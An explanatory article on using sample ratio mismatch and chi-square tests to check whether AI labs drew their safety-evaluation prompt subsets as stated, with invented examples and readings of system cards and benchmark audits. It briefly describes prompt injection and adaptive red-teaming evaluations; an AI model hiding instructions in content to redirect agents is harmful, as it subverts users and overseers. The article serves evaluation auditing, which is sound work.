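# Using the sample ratio mismatch test to check how a lab's safety evaluation subsets were drawn

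## What the sample ratio test does and what it would check at an AI lab

A sample ratio mismatch test compares the size of each group in an experiment with the size the design should have produced. Companies that run experiments on websites and apps use it to check that their random assignment worked. If the sizes differ by more than chance plausibly explains, experimenters call the difference a sample ratio mismatch, or SRM. The test requires only the group sizes and the intended proportions, and AI developers sometimes publish both in their reports on safety testing. An outsider might therefore be able to use it to check whether a lab chose its test material the way it says it did.

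In an invented example, a lab writes that it drew 1,000 prompts at random from a pool of 50,000 harmful requests and ran its new model on them. According to the pool's documentation, 40% of the requests concern fraud, 30% cybercrime, 20% self-harm and 10% biological weapons. A random draw of 1,000 should contain about 400, 300, 200 and 100 of these, but the lab's table shows 425, 310, 205 and 60. The sample has 40 fewer biological weapons prompts than expected, and that is the category where an unsafe answer could do the most damage. The shortfall could be bad luck, or it could mean that the lab did not draw the prompts at random.

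An item is one unit of an evaluation, such as a prompt, a task or a conversation. The frame is the full list of items from which the lab says it drew, here the pool of 50,000. A stratum is a labelled part of the frame, here a harm category. The evaluation subset is the 1,000 prompts the lab chose. The stated design is the lab's own account of how it chose them, here a simple random sample, which is a draw of fixed size in which every possible set of 1,000 prompts is equally likely.

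Labs also divide items between models. In red teaming, people or programs attack a model with prompts meant to make it produce something unsafe, and the lab reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. To compare an old version with a new one, the lab has to divide the attackers or their conversations between them, which is a red-team split. If the stated design is half and half, each version should get about 1,000 of 2,000 conversations. This is closer to the online experiment, with conversations in place of website visitors.

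### Randomised experiments and the chi-square statistic

In the simplest online experiment, or A/B test, software randomly assigns each visitor to the existing product (the control) or the same product with one change (the treatment). *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper on mistakes that experimenters at Microsoft made repeatedly, explains why this works. Random assignment spreads everything else, such as the effects of the season or a competitor's moves, evenly over the two groups, so a difference in behaviour between them must come from the change. This reasoning holds only if both groups are random draws from the same population. If they are, their sizes should match the intended ratio, apart from chance variation.

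The usual yardstick for chance variation is the chi-square goodness-of-fit test. For each group $i$, write $O_i$ for the observed count and $E_i$ for the expected count, which is the total number of items multiplied by the share that the design gives to that group. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Squaring each deviation keeps a surplus in one group from cancelling a shortfall in another. Dividing by the expected count makes 40 missing prompts count for more in a group that should have 100 than in one that should have 10,000.

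A larger statistic means a worse fit, but how large is too large depends on the number of groups. The chi-square distribution describes the values the statistic takes when the assignment follows the design. Its one parameter, the degrees of freedom, is the number of groups minus one for a plain check of group sizes. With two groups and a fixed total, for example, one count determines the other, so there is one degree of freedom. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the assignment followed the design.

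Lukas Vermeer, who built a browser extension that ran the test, works through two cases in *Frequently Asked Questions*, each with 1,000 visitors and a 50/50 design. If 502 visitors land in the control group and 498 in the treatment group, the statistic is 2²/500 + 2²/500 = 0.016 and the p-value is about 0.90, so the difference is unsurprising. If the counts are 600 and 400, the statistic is 100²/500 + 100²/500 = 40 and the p-value is about 0.00000000025, so something has gone wrong with the experiment.

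The same calculation applies to the invented lab case, which has four groups and therefore three degrees of freedom. Fraud contributes 25²/400, or about 1.6, cybercrime and self-harm together contribute less than 0.5, and biological weapons contributes 40²/100, or 16. The total is about 18.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004, meaning that a random draw would miss its targets by at least this much about four times in ten thousand. Drawing from a finite pool calls for a small correction, but it barely matters at these sizes.

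A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the design had worked as intended. The probability that it did also depends on how often such designs fail, which the p-value doesn't measure. This p-value therefore doesn't mean there is a 99.96% probability that the lab misdescribed its draw. Liu (2023) spends several pages on this error in the doctoral thesis *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation*.

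### What mismatches have turned out to be

The standard example, described by Dmitriev and colleagues, comes from the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news site. A team increased the number of slides in a picture carousel from 12 to 16 and expected visitors to engage more. Measured engagement instead fell markedly, and there was an SRM, with fewer users than expected in the treatment group. The team traced the mismatch to a filter that removed bots from the data. The filter relied partly on the number of distinct actions a user took, and the extra slides had made some real people so active that it classified them as bots and removed them. After the team tuned the filter, the mismatch disappeared and the experiment showed a large rise in engagement.

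So the true result was the reverse of the first one, and no one could have detected this from the engagement figures alone. Microsoft's 2020 article *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* notes that the missing users are often those the change affected most, so a shortfall in one group can distort the result far more than its size suggests. In another case, from *Frequently Asked Questions*, an experiment with a 50/50 design recorded 9,463 people in control and 7,681 in treatment, a chi-square statistic of about 185. The treatment page took around five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. On the recorded counts, the treatment had a slightly better conversion rate, 2.51% against 2.48%. If the 1,782 missing people had left without buying, the treatment's conversion rate was about 18% lower than control's.

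A mismatch does not reveal its own cause. Fabijan and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, compare it to a fever, which many different illnesses can produce. They drew on experiments in more than 25 products at four software companies and sorted the causes by the stage at which the fault enters. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, a companion page to Vermeer's, fills in the stages with examples:

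- Assignment: software sorted users into a thousand buckets and gave the control group one bucket too few, so that a 50/50 test ran as 49.9/50. This one was mostly harmless.
- Execution: one version redirects visitors to another page and some redirects fail, or it crashes and the record of the visit goes with it.
- Log processing: the MSN bot filter belongs here, as do faulty joins between data tables.
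- Analysis: the analyst keeps only the users who meet some condition, and the treatment changes who meets it.
- Interference from outside: users find out how to put themselves into the version with the discount, and post the link on a forum.

Some odd mismatches arise at the analysis stage. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes a LinkedIn experiment on recommending jobs to members who were not actively looking for one. The treatment, a better algorithm, got more of them to look at job pages. A separate classifier then relabelled some of these members as active job seekers, which removed them from the experiment and shrank the treatment group.

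Faults like these were common at the companies that first published figures. Fabijan and colleagues found an SRM in about 6% of the experiments that Microsoft ran within a year, and Chen and colleagues wrote that about 10% of LinkedIn's triggered experiments "used to suffer from bias". A triggered experiment counts only the users who reached the part of the product that the change affects. Both figures are past rates at companies that had already spent years fixing causes. Chance explains very little of them. A speaker in a talk on the site of VWO, which sells testing software, noted that Microsoft used a strict threshold of 0.001, so only about 0.1% of sound experiments would fail. The same speaker put the usual rate for teams new to experimentation at 10 to 15%.

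Strict thresholds are normal for this test because tracing the cause of a mismatch is slow, and a false alarm wastes that work. Microsoft's article gives a threshold of 0.0005. Spotify's *Sample Ratio Mismatch* gives 0.001 as typical when every experiment is checked automatically, and Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. The invented lab's p-value of 0.0004 would fail the check at both companies, though only narrowly at Microsoft.

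### Why the test works there, and what changes for an outsider

Online experimenters know the ratio they are testing against because they set it. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes the typical arrangement, in which each new user is independently assigned to one of the versions with probabilities fixed in advance. The expected counts are those probabilities multiplied by the number of users, so they require no estimation or interpretation.

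They also have many users. Liu gives the example of a 50/50 split that comes out at 105 to 95, which is common, and one that comes out at 1,050,000 to 950,000, which should not happen. The proportions are identical, but the chi-square statistic is 0.5 in the small experiment and 5,000 in the large one.

The people who run the platform also want to find the fault, because a wrong answer costs the company money, millions of dollars in some of the experiments that Dmitriev and colleagues consider. Individual teams can be less impartial. According to the same paper, the owner of a disappointing experiment is prone to keep subdividing the users until some subgroup shows the hoped-for effect. But Microsoft's platform checks the counts before it reveals any results, so the owner has little opportunity to adjust them first. If the check fails, the company can go through its logs browser by browser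 and stage by stage.

Someone who reads a developer's report from outside keeps the arithmetic and loses much of the rest.

The most serious loss is the designed ratio. The reader has to reconstruct it from the lab's prose, and also needs the make-up of the frame (the full collection the sample was drawn from), which the lab may not have published. OpenAI, for example, reports on its alignment blog that it sampled a random subset of roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, had five of its models write new final replies, and graded the replies on 19 categories of misalignment and safety failure. The design is explicit and the frame is public, which is about as much as an outsider can hope for, but "roughly 100,000" is not an exact count. The 19 categories also cannot serve as strata, because they describe what the models did with the conversations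 after the draw, and the design sets no expected number of deceptive replies, for instance. An auditor would need counts by some label that the conversations already carried, such as language or date, to compare with the whole collection.

The test is less sensitive with smaller samples. If the invented lab had drawn 200 prompts and reported the same proportions (85, 62, 41 and 12), the statistic would fall from 18.0 to 3.6 and the p-value would rise to about 0.31. The test would not flag a mismatch, even though the biological weapons category would still be 40% short.

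A developer also usually has a motive to choose a flattering subset, because it benefits from a good safety result and decides what goes into its report. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standard disclosures about AI evaluations, warns that even technically rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if the developer reports them selectively or obscurely. The test was developed in online experiments to catch accidents, which tend to disturb the counts because nobody is controlling them. A lab that wanted a flattering subset could pick the easier prompts within each category and still match every expected count.

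Still, most of what goes wrong in a safety evaluation may well be accidental too, and the stages of the online taxonomy mostly apply. A script can draw from an outdated copy of the frame. Long tasks can time out. An automatic grader can fail to parse some answers, and an analyst can then restrict the results to "valid" items. The last two closely resemble the MSN bot filter, because whether an item is kept depends on what the model did with it, which statisticians call selection on the outcome. If the unparseable answers were disproportionately the unsafe ones, the published attack success rate would be too low, even if nobody at the lab intended it. The counts would show the loss only if it fell more heavily on some strata than on others.

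An outsider who found such a gap could rarely trace its cause, because they would have only a published table, while an experimenter has logs. Their next step would probably be to write to the lab.

Searches found no published audit that applies the test to a lab's safety evaluations. The closest work is by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which checked the scores that developers report for their own models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch used a z-test at the 0.05 level to compare each reported score with its own measurement of the same model. This tests whether a score is plausible, but not how developers chose the items. One reason for the lack of audits may be that the labs' reports contain too little information. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that systematic analysis from public information is impossible, although that statement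 is about how hard the companies tried to draw out their models' abilities, not how they sampled items. The case for a count audit therefore has to rest on the statistics and on what similar audits have found in clinical trials and on a public leaderboard of AI models.

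## Recovering the stated design and the counts from a lab's report

An auditor usually has to collect the expected and actual group sizes from the text, tables and captions of a long report, and sometimes has to calculate a size from a percentage.

### From the frame to the published score

A complete account of a subset gives the size of the frame (the full set of items the lab chose from), the size of each stratum in it, the selection rule, the planned sample size, and the numbers of items the lab drew, ran, scored and reported, preferably broken down by stratum. The last four numbers can differ because items can drop out at any step after the draw.

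The later numbers matter because a fault can enter after a sound draw. The invented lab's table had 60 biological weapons prompts among 1,000, where a random draw should give about 100. Suppose the auditor writes to the lab and learns that it really drew 1,050 prompts, and that the published 1,000 are the ones that were left at the end:

| Stage | All prompts | Biological weapons prompts |
|---|---|---|
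| Frame | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Drawn | 1,050 | 104 |
| Run | 1,046 | 103 |
| Scored | 1,000 | 60 |
| Reported | 1,000 | 60 |

The draw was fine, since 104 is almost exactly a tenth of 1,050. The mismatch arose during scoring, when the automatic grader failed on 46 answers, 43 of them to biological weapons prompts. From the published table alone, the auditor could have correctly concluded that the 1,000 prompts don't look like a random sample of the frame, but would probably have blamed the draw.

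Labs often run each item several times. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. (A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model.) To test whether the model refuses malicious requests when it works as a coding agent, Anthropic used 61 prompts that the model should refuse and 61 that it should help with, and ran each ten times, for 1,220 tests. A count test has to use the 122 prompts, because counting every run would multiply the chi-square statistic by ten without adding any information about how Anthropic chose the prompts.

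A lab can also leave scored runs out of its report. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without the usual safety training could run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. It ran two scenarios eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 48 runs, and reported median scores from the 16 runs at the hardest level. Anthropic states this rule and applies it to every model in the comparison, so the gap is harmless. If a lab doesn't explain such a gap, the auditor should ask about it.

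### Which designs leave a count to chance

The test can give a p-value only for a count that the design leaves to chance, and many evaluation designs have none.

If a lab sets out to run 500 tasks, the total should be 500. If it sets a quota of 100 prompts for each of four harm categories, each count should be 100. If the table instead shows 100, 100, 100 and 80, the lab should explain the 20 missing prompts whatever the sample size, because a quota fixes the counts in advance and chance can't account for a shortfall. An auditor who ran a chi-square test with equal shares of the 380 prompts as the expected counts would get a statistic of about 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.37, and would wrongly accept the table. Even a perfect match is weak evidence that the prompts were drawn fairly, since a lab can fill a quota with easy prompts.

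A simple random sample fixes the total number of prompts, but the number from each category varies by chance. In a draw of 1,000 from the invented pool, the number of biological weapons prompts averages 100, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 9.4. A count of 60 is more than four standard deviations below the average.

Labs also sample users' conversations with deployed models. If the software keeps each conversation independently with a probability of 1%, even the total is random. Out of 2 million conversations it would keep about 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 141, so a reported total of 19,500 would have a p-value of about 0.0004. A script that keeps every hundredth conversation also samples 1%, but it would keep exactly 20,000. If the lab used that script, a total of 19,500 means that 500 conversations are missing.

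Random assignment has the same complication, because "we randomly assigned conversations to models" can describe two different procedures. Suppose a lab divides 2,000 red-team conversations between an old and a new model, and the split is 1,030 to 970. If the lab flipped a coin for each conversation, this split is unsurprising, with a p-value of about 0.18. If it shuffled the list and cut it in half, each model would have received exactly 1,000, so the conversations or their assignments must have changed afterwards. The auditor may have to ask which procedure the lab used.

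Some designs have no chance model. Experts may write the items or pick them by hand. A lab may filter a pool by difficulty, for example by keeping only the items that an earlier model failed. In adaptive red teaming, the attacker chooses each attempt based on the model's last response, so the number of attempts in each category depends partly on how the model behaves. These designs are often better than a random sample for finding a model's weaknesses, but they don't imply an expected count for any category, so the auditor has no basis for calling an observed count surprising.

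Labs use "sampled", "selected" and "drawn from" for all of these designs, so the auditor can't tell which one a lab used from the verb. Even the word "random" may not mean that a count test applies. In one of its hacking tests, Anthropic gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and ran five trials on each. It calculated one of its measures from "a randomly chosen subset of three trials". The trials were chosen at random, but the count is always three, so a count test can't check how they were chosen.

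### What one current system card provides

Anthropic's card is dated 1 September 2026 and covers the previous version of its models. Anthropic released their successors on 9 November, the date on its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card is long and fairly detailed, so it is a fair test of the method, though one developer's card can't show how the whole industry reports.

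The table below lists ten evaluations from the card. Several concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in material it will read, such as an email. "Arithmetic check" means the auditor can confirm that the published figures agree with one another but cannot calculate a p-value.

| Evaluation | Size | Frame and strata | Selection rule | Count test possible? |
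|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmful requests | Not given | 16 policy areas, 7 languages; no totals | Not given | No: numbers missing |
| Malicious use of a coding agent | 61 harmful and 61 permitted prompts | Frame not given | Not given | Arithmetic check only |
| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks | 3 risk areas; no totals | Same set as in an earlier card | Arithmetic check only |
| Election integrity | 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts | Based on patterns in real use; frame not given | Not given | Arithmetic check only |
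| Political even-handedness | 1,350 prompt pairs | Public set; 150 topics, 9 task types | Whole set | Arithmetic check only |
| Prompt injection benchmark | 1,804 attacks | Competition entries, number not given; 37 scenarios | Attacks that transferred well between models | No: filtered by success |
| Prompt injection in coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Frame not given | Attacker trained on the same scenarios | No: adaptive |
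| Prompt injection in a browser | 110 environments | Frame not given | Curated so that the model always meets the attack | No: hand-picked |
| Finding flaws in open-source software | Roughly 830 entry points | Public Google collection; 228 projects, no totals | Known crashing inputs; otherwise not given | No: no chance model stated |
| Cybersecurity traffic (two samples) | Not given | Traffic picked up by monitoring; traffic from two older models | "Sampled"; no rate | In principle, but numbers missing |

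An outsider can't calculate a p-value for any of the ten sets. For most of them, the reason is the design rather than the reporting. Anthropic gives exact sizes for seven and an approximate size for an eighth, but it built or chose those sets in ways that meant no count depended on chance. The political test is the clearest example, since 150 topics times 9 task types makes exactly 1,350 pairs, which anyone can check against the public set.

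The traffic samples come closest to a testable design. To find out how often its safeguards block legitimate security work, Anthropic sampled "a general mixture of cyber-related traffic" from two older models and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. If Anthropic had drawn the sample at random and published the volume of traffic, the sampling rate and the number of sessions drawn, an auditor could test whether that number matched the rate. The auditor would also want the number of sessions the language model then excluded, because that step could change the mix of sessions without affecting the draw.

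The missing numbers matter most for the single-turn harmful requests, which produce one of the card's headline safety figures. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. It says most of the gap comes from requests about illegal substances, and it refers readers to the Opus 5 card for the method. The overall figure is an average over 16 policy areas, so it depends on how many prompts each area contributes. As an invented example, suppose a model responds harmlessly to 70% of the illegal substances prompts and 97% of the rest. The overall rate is 95.3% if illegal substances make up one sixteenth of the set and 93.6% if they make up one eighth. That difference is about as large as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Comparing models on the same prompts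 avoids this problem, but it may remain when the figures come from different cards. Anthropic repeatedly notes that results for older models vary from earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates".

The prompt injection benchmark shows how an evaluation set can change for a defensible reason. Gray Swan, a security company, built it from attacks that people submitted in its public competitions. Models that were targets in those competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because entrants often tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic reports only models that were not targets. Dropping some older models made more data usable, and Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The set of items therefore depends on which models Anthropic compares, and the attack success rates in this card and an earlier one come from different tests, even though the benchmark has the same name.

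Reports also give counts for groups of people. The blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newer models' system card on a biology exercise with 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one about rare earths. If these were 32 different people and the organisers flipped a coin for each, an exact tie would happen about 14% of the time. It would always happen if they set aside 16 places for each scenario. The tie fits both designs, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether the assignment was random.

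### Counts that percentages give away

When a lab leaves out the number of items it scored, an auditor can sometimes work it out from the reported percentages. Anthropic's malicious computer use test has 112 tasks, so with one run per task, a refusal rate has to be a whole number divided by 112. The reported rate for Mythos 5.1 is 85.71%, which is 96 out of 112. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, an average of results with and without extended reasoning, is 84.68%. That doesn't fit 112 tasks in each setting, where the nearest possible averages are 84.38% and 84.82%. It does fit 188 out of 222, which could mean that one task went unscored in each setting. The figure could also have another explanation, such as being carried over from an older version of the test. Losing two results would hardly matter, but the check takes a minute and gives the auditor a precise question to ask the lab.

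Margins of error can also help recover the counts. In the election test, the 99.67% for harmful requests is 299 out of 300, and the published margin of 0.66 percentage points matches a 95% confidence interval for one failure in 300, so Anthropic appears to have scored each of the 300 prompts once. For the single-turn harmful requests, the margins don't reveal the number of prompts. Fable 5.1's margin of 0.73 points would imply about 3,600 independent prompts, and Opus 5's margin of 0.16 points would imply about 53,000. Both models presumably faced much the same set, so the margins probably reflect different numbers of runs per prompt or different ways of handling repeats.

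In the coding version of the prompt injection test, the design gives 40 times 200, or 8,000 attempts. Fable 5.1's safeguards send to an older model any requests that look like cyberattacks. With the stronger of two automated attackers, Anthropic reports that about 64% of requests went to the older model and that Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826. If 2,826 is 36% of the total, the total is about 7,850. Assuming one request per attempt, that would leave about 150 attempts without a usable answer, or between about 40 and 260 allowing for rounding. In the same discussion, Anthropic refers to "the requests that received a valid response", which suggests that some did not get one. The loss is small, but an auditor would want to know what those attempts had in common.

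### A subset chosen because models failed it

A sample that is far from random can still be informative if the developer explains how it chose the items. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is an example. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source Python programs, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500 good ones, which became SWE-bench Verified. This subset measures coding ability, which OpenAI also tracks under its framework for managing severe risks.

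By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks, took the 138 (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 didn't consistently solve, and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which works out to 82 tasks. In 49 the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, in 26 they checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems.

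OpenAI disclosed that it selected the 138 tasks on the outcome, so a count test would add little. An auditor could compare the mix of source programs in the 138 tasks with the mix in all 500, but a mismatch would only confirm that the subset isn't random. An outsider also couldn't rebuild the subset from the description, because OpenAI doesn't define "consistently" or include the results of the 64 runs.

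The 59.4% describes the 138 reviewed tasks and is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Because the engineers reviewed all 138, the figure has no sampling error, only any errors the reviewers made. Across all 500 tasks, the flawed share is at least 16.4%, from the 82 flawed tasks found, and would be 88.8% if all 362 unreviewed tasks were also flawed.

The true figure is probably much nearer the minimum. If o3 solves a task repeatedly, the task's tests evidently accept some solution, so tests that reject correct work should be rarer among the 362. Some may remain, because a model may have seen the official solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the program's release notes that the tests required but the task didn't mention. The audit was also poorly suited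 to finding tests that are too lenient, because a test that accepts an incomplete fix makes a task easier to pass, and such tasks would tend to end up among the 362.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did find lenient tests in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Human reviewers marked 249 of these as broken, and a separate review by AI agents under human supervision marked 200. For 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, lenient tests were the fault the human reviewers chose most often.

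The two audits use different denominators. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a share of the audited tasks only, while OpenAI gives the later results for SWE-Bench Pro, 34.1% and 27.4%, as shares of all 731 tasks. As shares of the 286 tasks under review, they would be 87% and 70%. As shares of the whole benchmark, the figures are 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified and 27.4% for SWE-Bench Pro. Comparing 59.4% with 27.4% would wrongly suggest that the older benchmark had twice the rate of flaws. Even the whole-benchmark comparison is rough, because the later audit at least screened every task and the earlier one looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with.

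### Whether audit cards would supply the numbers

The disclosure proposal *Audit Cards* is meant to fix gaps in evaluation reports, but its checklist has no question about how a lab chose the test items. The checklist covers who carried out an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who paid them, and who reviewed the work. A lab that completed it would also have to explain how it recruited its auditors, by what criteria, and whether there was an open call.

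The checklist's questions about exclusions concern parts of the system that the evaluators left out of scope. The proposal mentions "constraints in data sampling" as a limitation to acknowledge, and for benchmark details it refers readers to separate work that sets out 46 best practices. It is more about the context of an evaluation than the procedure, so the omission is reasonable. Still, a lab could answer every question honestly and leave out the frame size, the stratum totals and every later count.

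Existing reports fall short even of the broader standard. *Audit Cards* scores 20 of them, published between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average is 1.15 for procedure (how the evaluation worked) and 0.86 across all headings. Even a report that scored 2 for procedure might not state any counts, because the scale measures how thoroughly a report describes its methods in general.

The simplest fix would be to add the eight parts of the flow to the checklist's questions on procedure. Labs have good reasons to keep some test prompts secret, since a published prompt can end up in training data or help an attacker, but they can usually publish the number of prompts in each category without revealing the prompts. Anthropic already does part of this for one of its automated red-teaming tests, in which a model tries to get help with cyberattacks. It reports that it removed two tasks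 that had stopped working, added seven, and ran the suite eight times per model. It names the kinds of task in the suite but doesn't give the number of each kind or the total.

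## Choosing the test and calculating what it can detect

Once an auditor has the counts and the stated design, they choose a test that matches how the design uses randomness, then calculate how large a mismatch must be for the test to detect it.

### Matching the test to the design

If software keeps each conversation independently with a fixed probability, the number it keeps follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With $M$ conversations and a probability $q$ of keeping each one, the expected number kept is $Mq$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{Mq(1-q)}$. The auditor divides the difference between the reported and expected numbers by the standard deviation and looks up the p-value.

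If the lab also breaks the sample down by language, each language has its own binomial count, and checking them together can reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the total. Suppose a lab samples 1% of 2 million conversations: 1.2 million in English, 500,000 in Spanish and 300,000 in other languages. It should keep about 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000, and it reports 12,050, 5,020 and 2,800. The total is 130 short, which has a p-value of about 0.36. To test the breakdown, the auditor squares each gap, divides it by that count's variance and adds up the results. The sum is about 13.8, nearly all of it from the other languages. With three degrees of freedom, rather than two, because this design doesn't fix the total, the p-value is about 0.003.

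When software assigns each item independently to one of several groups, the counts follow the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. The plain chi-square test is made for this design.

In a simple random sample from a frame, the lab can't draw the same prompt twice. Each biological weapons prompt it draws leaves fewer for the next draw, so the counts vary less than they would under independent assignment. They follow the multivariate hypergeometric distribution, so the chi-square statistic needs a correction.

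| Stated design | Distribution of the counts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each conversation with probability $q$ | Binomial | Gap divided by the standard deviation |
| Assign each item independently to a group | Multinomial | Chi-square |
| Draw $n$ items from a frame of $N$ without replacement | Multivariate hypergeometric | Chi-square times $(N-1)/(N-n)$ |
| Fill quotas, or shuffle a list and cut it in half | None, because the counts are fixed | Arithmetic check |

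### Correcting for a finite frame

The correction arises because a lab that drew every item in the frame would get each category's exact total. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (Duan, 2021) uses this fact to derive the variance of the counts.

Take one category and score each draw 1 if the prompt belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Call the variance of a single score $v$. Over all $N$ draws, the scores add up to a constant, so the first score has zero covariance with the sum. That zero is made up of the first score's own variance, $v$, and its covariance with each of the other $N-1$ scores. By symmetry those covariances are equal, so each must be $-v/(N-1)$. The variance of the count after $n$ draws is then the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

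$$nv - n(n-1)\frac{v}{N-1} = nv\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right) = nv\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

With independent draws the variance would be $nv$. Drawing without replacement multiplies this variance and the covariances between categories by $(N-n)/(N-1)$, so the chi-square statistic is too small by the same factor. Multiplying the statistic by $(N-1)/(N-n)$ restores its usual scale.

Suppose a lab says it drew 1,000 prompts at random from a frame of 4,000, with 1,000 prompts in each of four categories. It should have about 250 from each and reports 290, 260, 240 and 210. The uncorrected statistic is

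$$\frac{40^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 + 40^2}{250} = 13.6$$

With three degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0035. The correction factor of 3,999/3,000, or about 1.33, raises the statistic to 18.1 and lowers the p-value to about 0.0004. An auditor using Microsoft's threshold of 0.0005 would flag this table only after applying the correction.

The size of the correction depends on the share of the frame that the lab drew. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the same factor to the average scores of AI agents, calculates that the standard error falls by 5% when the sample is a tenth of the population and by 29% when it is half. The chi-square statistic would rise by about 11% in the first case and double in the second. *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations* (2018) cites a rule of thumb that the correction can be ignored when the sample is less than a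 tenth of the population. For the invented lab that drew 1,000 prompts from 50,000, the correction raises the statistic only from 18.0 to 18.4. But it takes just one multiplication, so an auditor who knows the frame's size may as well always make it.

The correction only raises the statistic, so leaving it out can hide a mismatch but can't create one. The opposite is true when the auditor is looking for counts that match too well.

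### Small expected counts

The chi-square distribution only approximates the true distribution of the statistic, and the approximation is poor when some expected counts are small. A common rule is that every group should have an expected count of at least five. This condition can easily fail in safety evaluations, since the most dangerous categories are often the smallest.

Suppose 40 of the 4,000 prompts in a frame concern chemical weapons, and a lab draws 40 prompts at random. It should get 0.4 chemical weapons prompts on average, but it gets three. The corrected chi-square statistic for chemical weapons against everything else is about 17.2, with a p-value of about 0.00003. Adding up the hypergeometric probabilities of drawing three or more gives the exact p-value, about 0.007. The chi-square approximation makes the result look about 200 times rarer than it is. Drawing three is fairly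 unlikely, but it would not justify writing to the lab.

With several categories, an exact test adds up the probabilities of all the tables that are no more likely than the observed one. A computer can work through the roughly 168 million ways to divide 1,000 items among four categories, but with 16 categories there are too many to list. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (2020) reduces the work by starting at the expected counts and searching outwards. The tables that a test would accept are relatively few and close together, so the algorithm can find them and subtract their total probability from one.

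Simulation is usually easier. The auditor programs the stated design, runs it 100,000 times and counts how often the simulated table fits the expected counts at least as badly as the published one. If the true p-value is 0.0005, about 50 runs will, give or take 7, which is precise enough for most purposes. Simulation also works for designs that have no textbook formula, such as sampling whole conversations and then counting their individual messages.

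### Items that come in clusters

All of these tests assume that each item is assigned independently, which is often untrue in red teaming. Suppose a lab's design splits attacks evenly between two models, and the lab reports 10,000 attacks, with 5,200 on the old model and 4,800 on the new one. The chi-square statistic is 200²/5,000 + 200²/5,000 = 16, and the p-value is about 0.00006.

Now suppose that 1,000 red-teamers made ten attacks each, and that the lab assigned each person to one model. The lab then made 1,000 random assignments, not 10,000, with 520 people assigned to one model and 480 to the other. The statistic for the people is 20²/500 + 20²/500 = 1.6, and the p-value is about 0.21, so the split is unremarkable.

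Survey statisticians call this factor of ten the design effect. For clusters of equal size $m$ it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the items in a cluster are. It is 1 if all of a person's attacks go to the same model, which gives a design effect of 10 here, and 0 if the lab tosses a coin for every attack. Dividing chi-square by the design effect is known as the first-order Rao–Scott correction. Without some such correction, according to *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019), a test on clustered data can raise false alarms much more often than its threshold implies. With two groups, one division is enough in large samples. With more groups it is an approximation, because different parts of the statistic can need different divisors.

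In practice, red-teamers make different numbers of attacks, and a few very active ones make the problem worse. If the lab assigns whole people, the design effect is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of attacks. Suppose 900 people make 5 attacks each and 100 people make 55 each. There are still 10,000 attacks from 1,000 people, but the design effect is 32.5. Dividing the statistic of 16 by 32.5 reduces it to about 0.5.

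If a lab doesn't publish the number of attacks per person, the auditor can calculate how large the design effect would have to be to explain the result. With two groups, a threshold of 0.0005 corresponds to a chi-square of about 12.1, so any design effect above 1.32 would bring the chi-square of 16 below the threshold. If the lab assigned people rather than individual attacks, two attacks per person would be enough. A split like this is therefore weak evidence until the auditor knows what the lab randomised.

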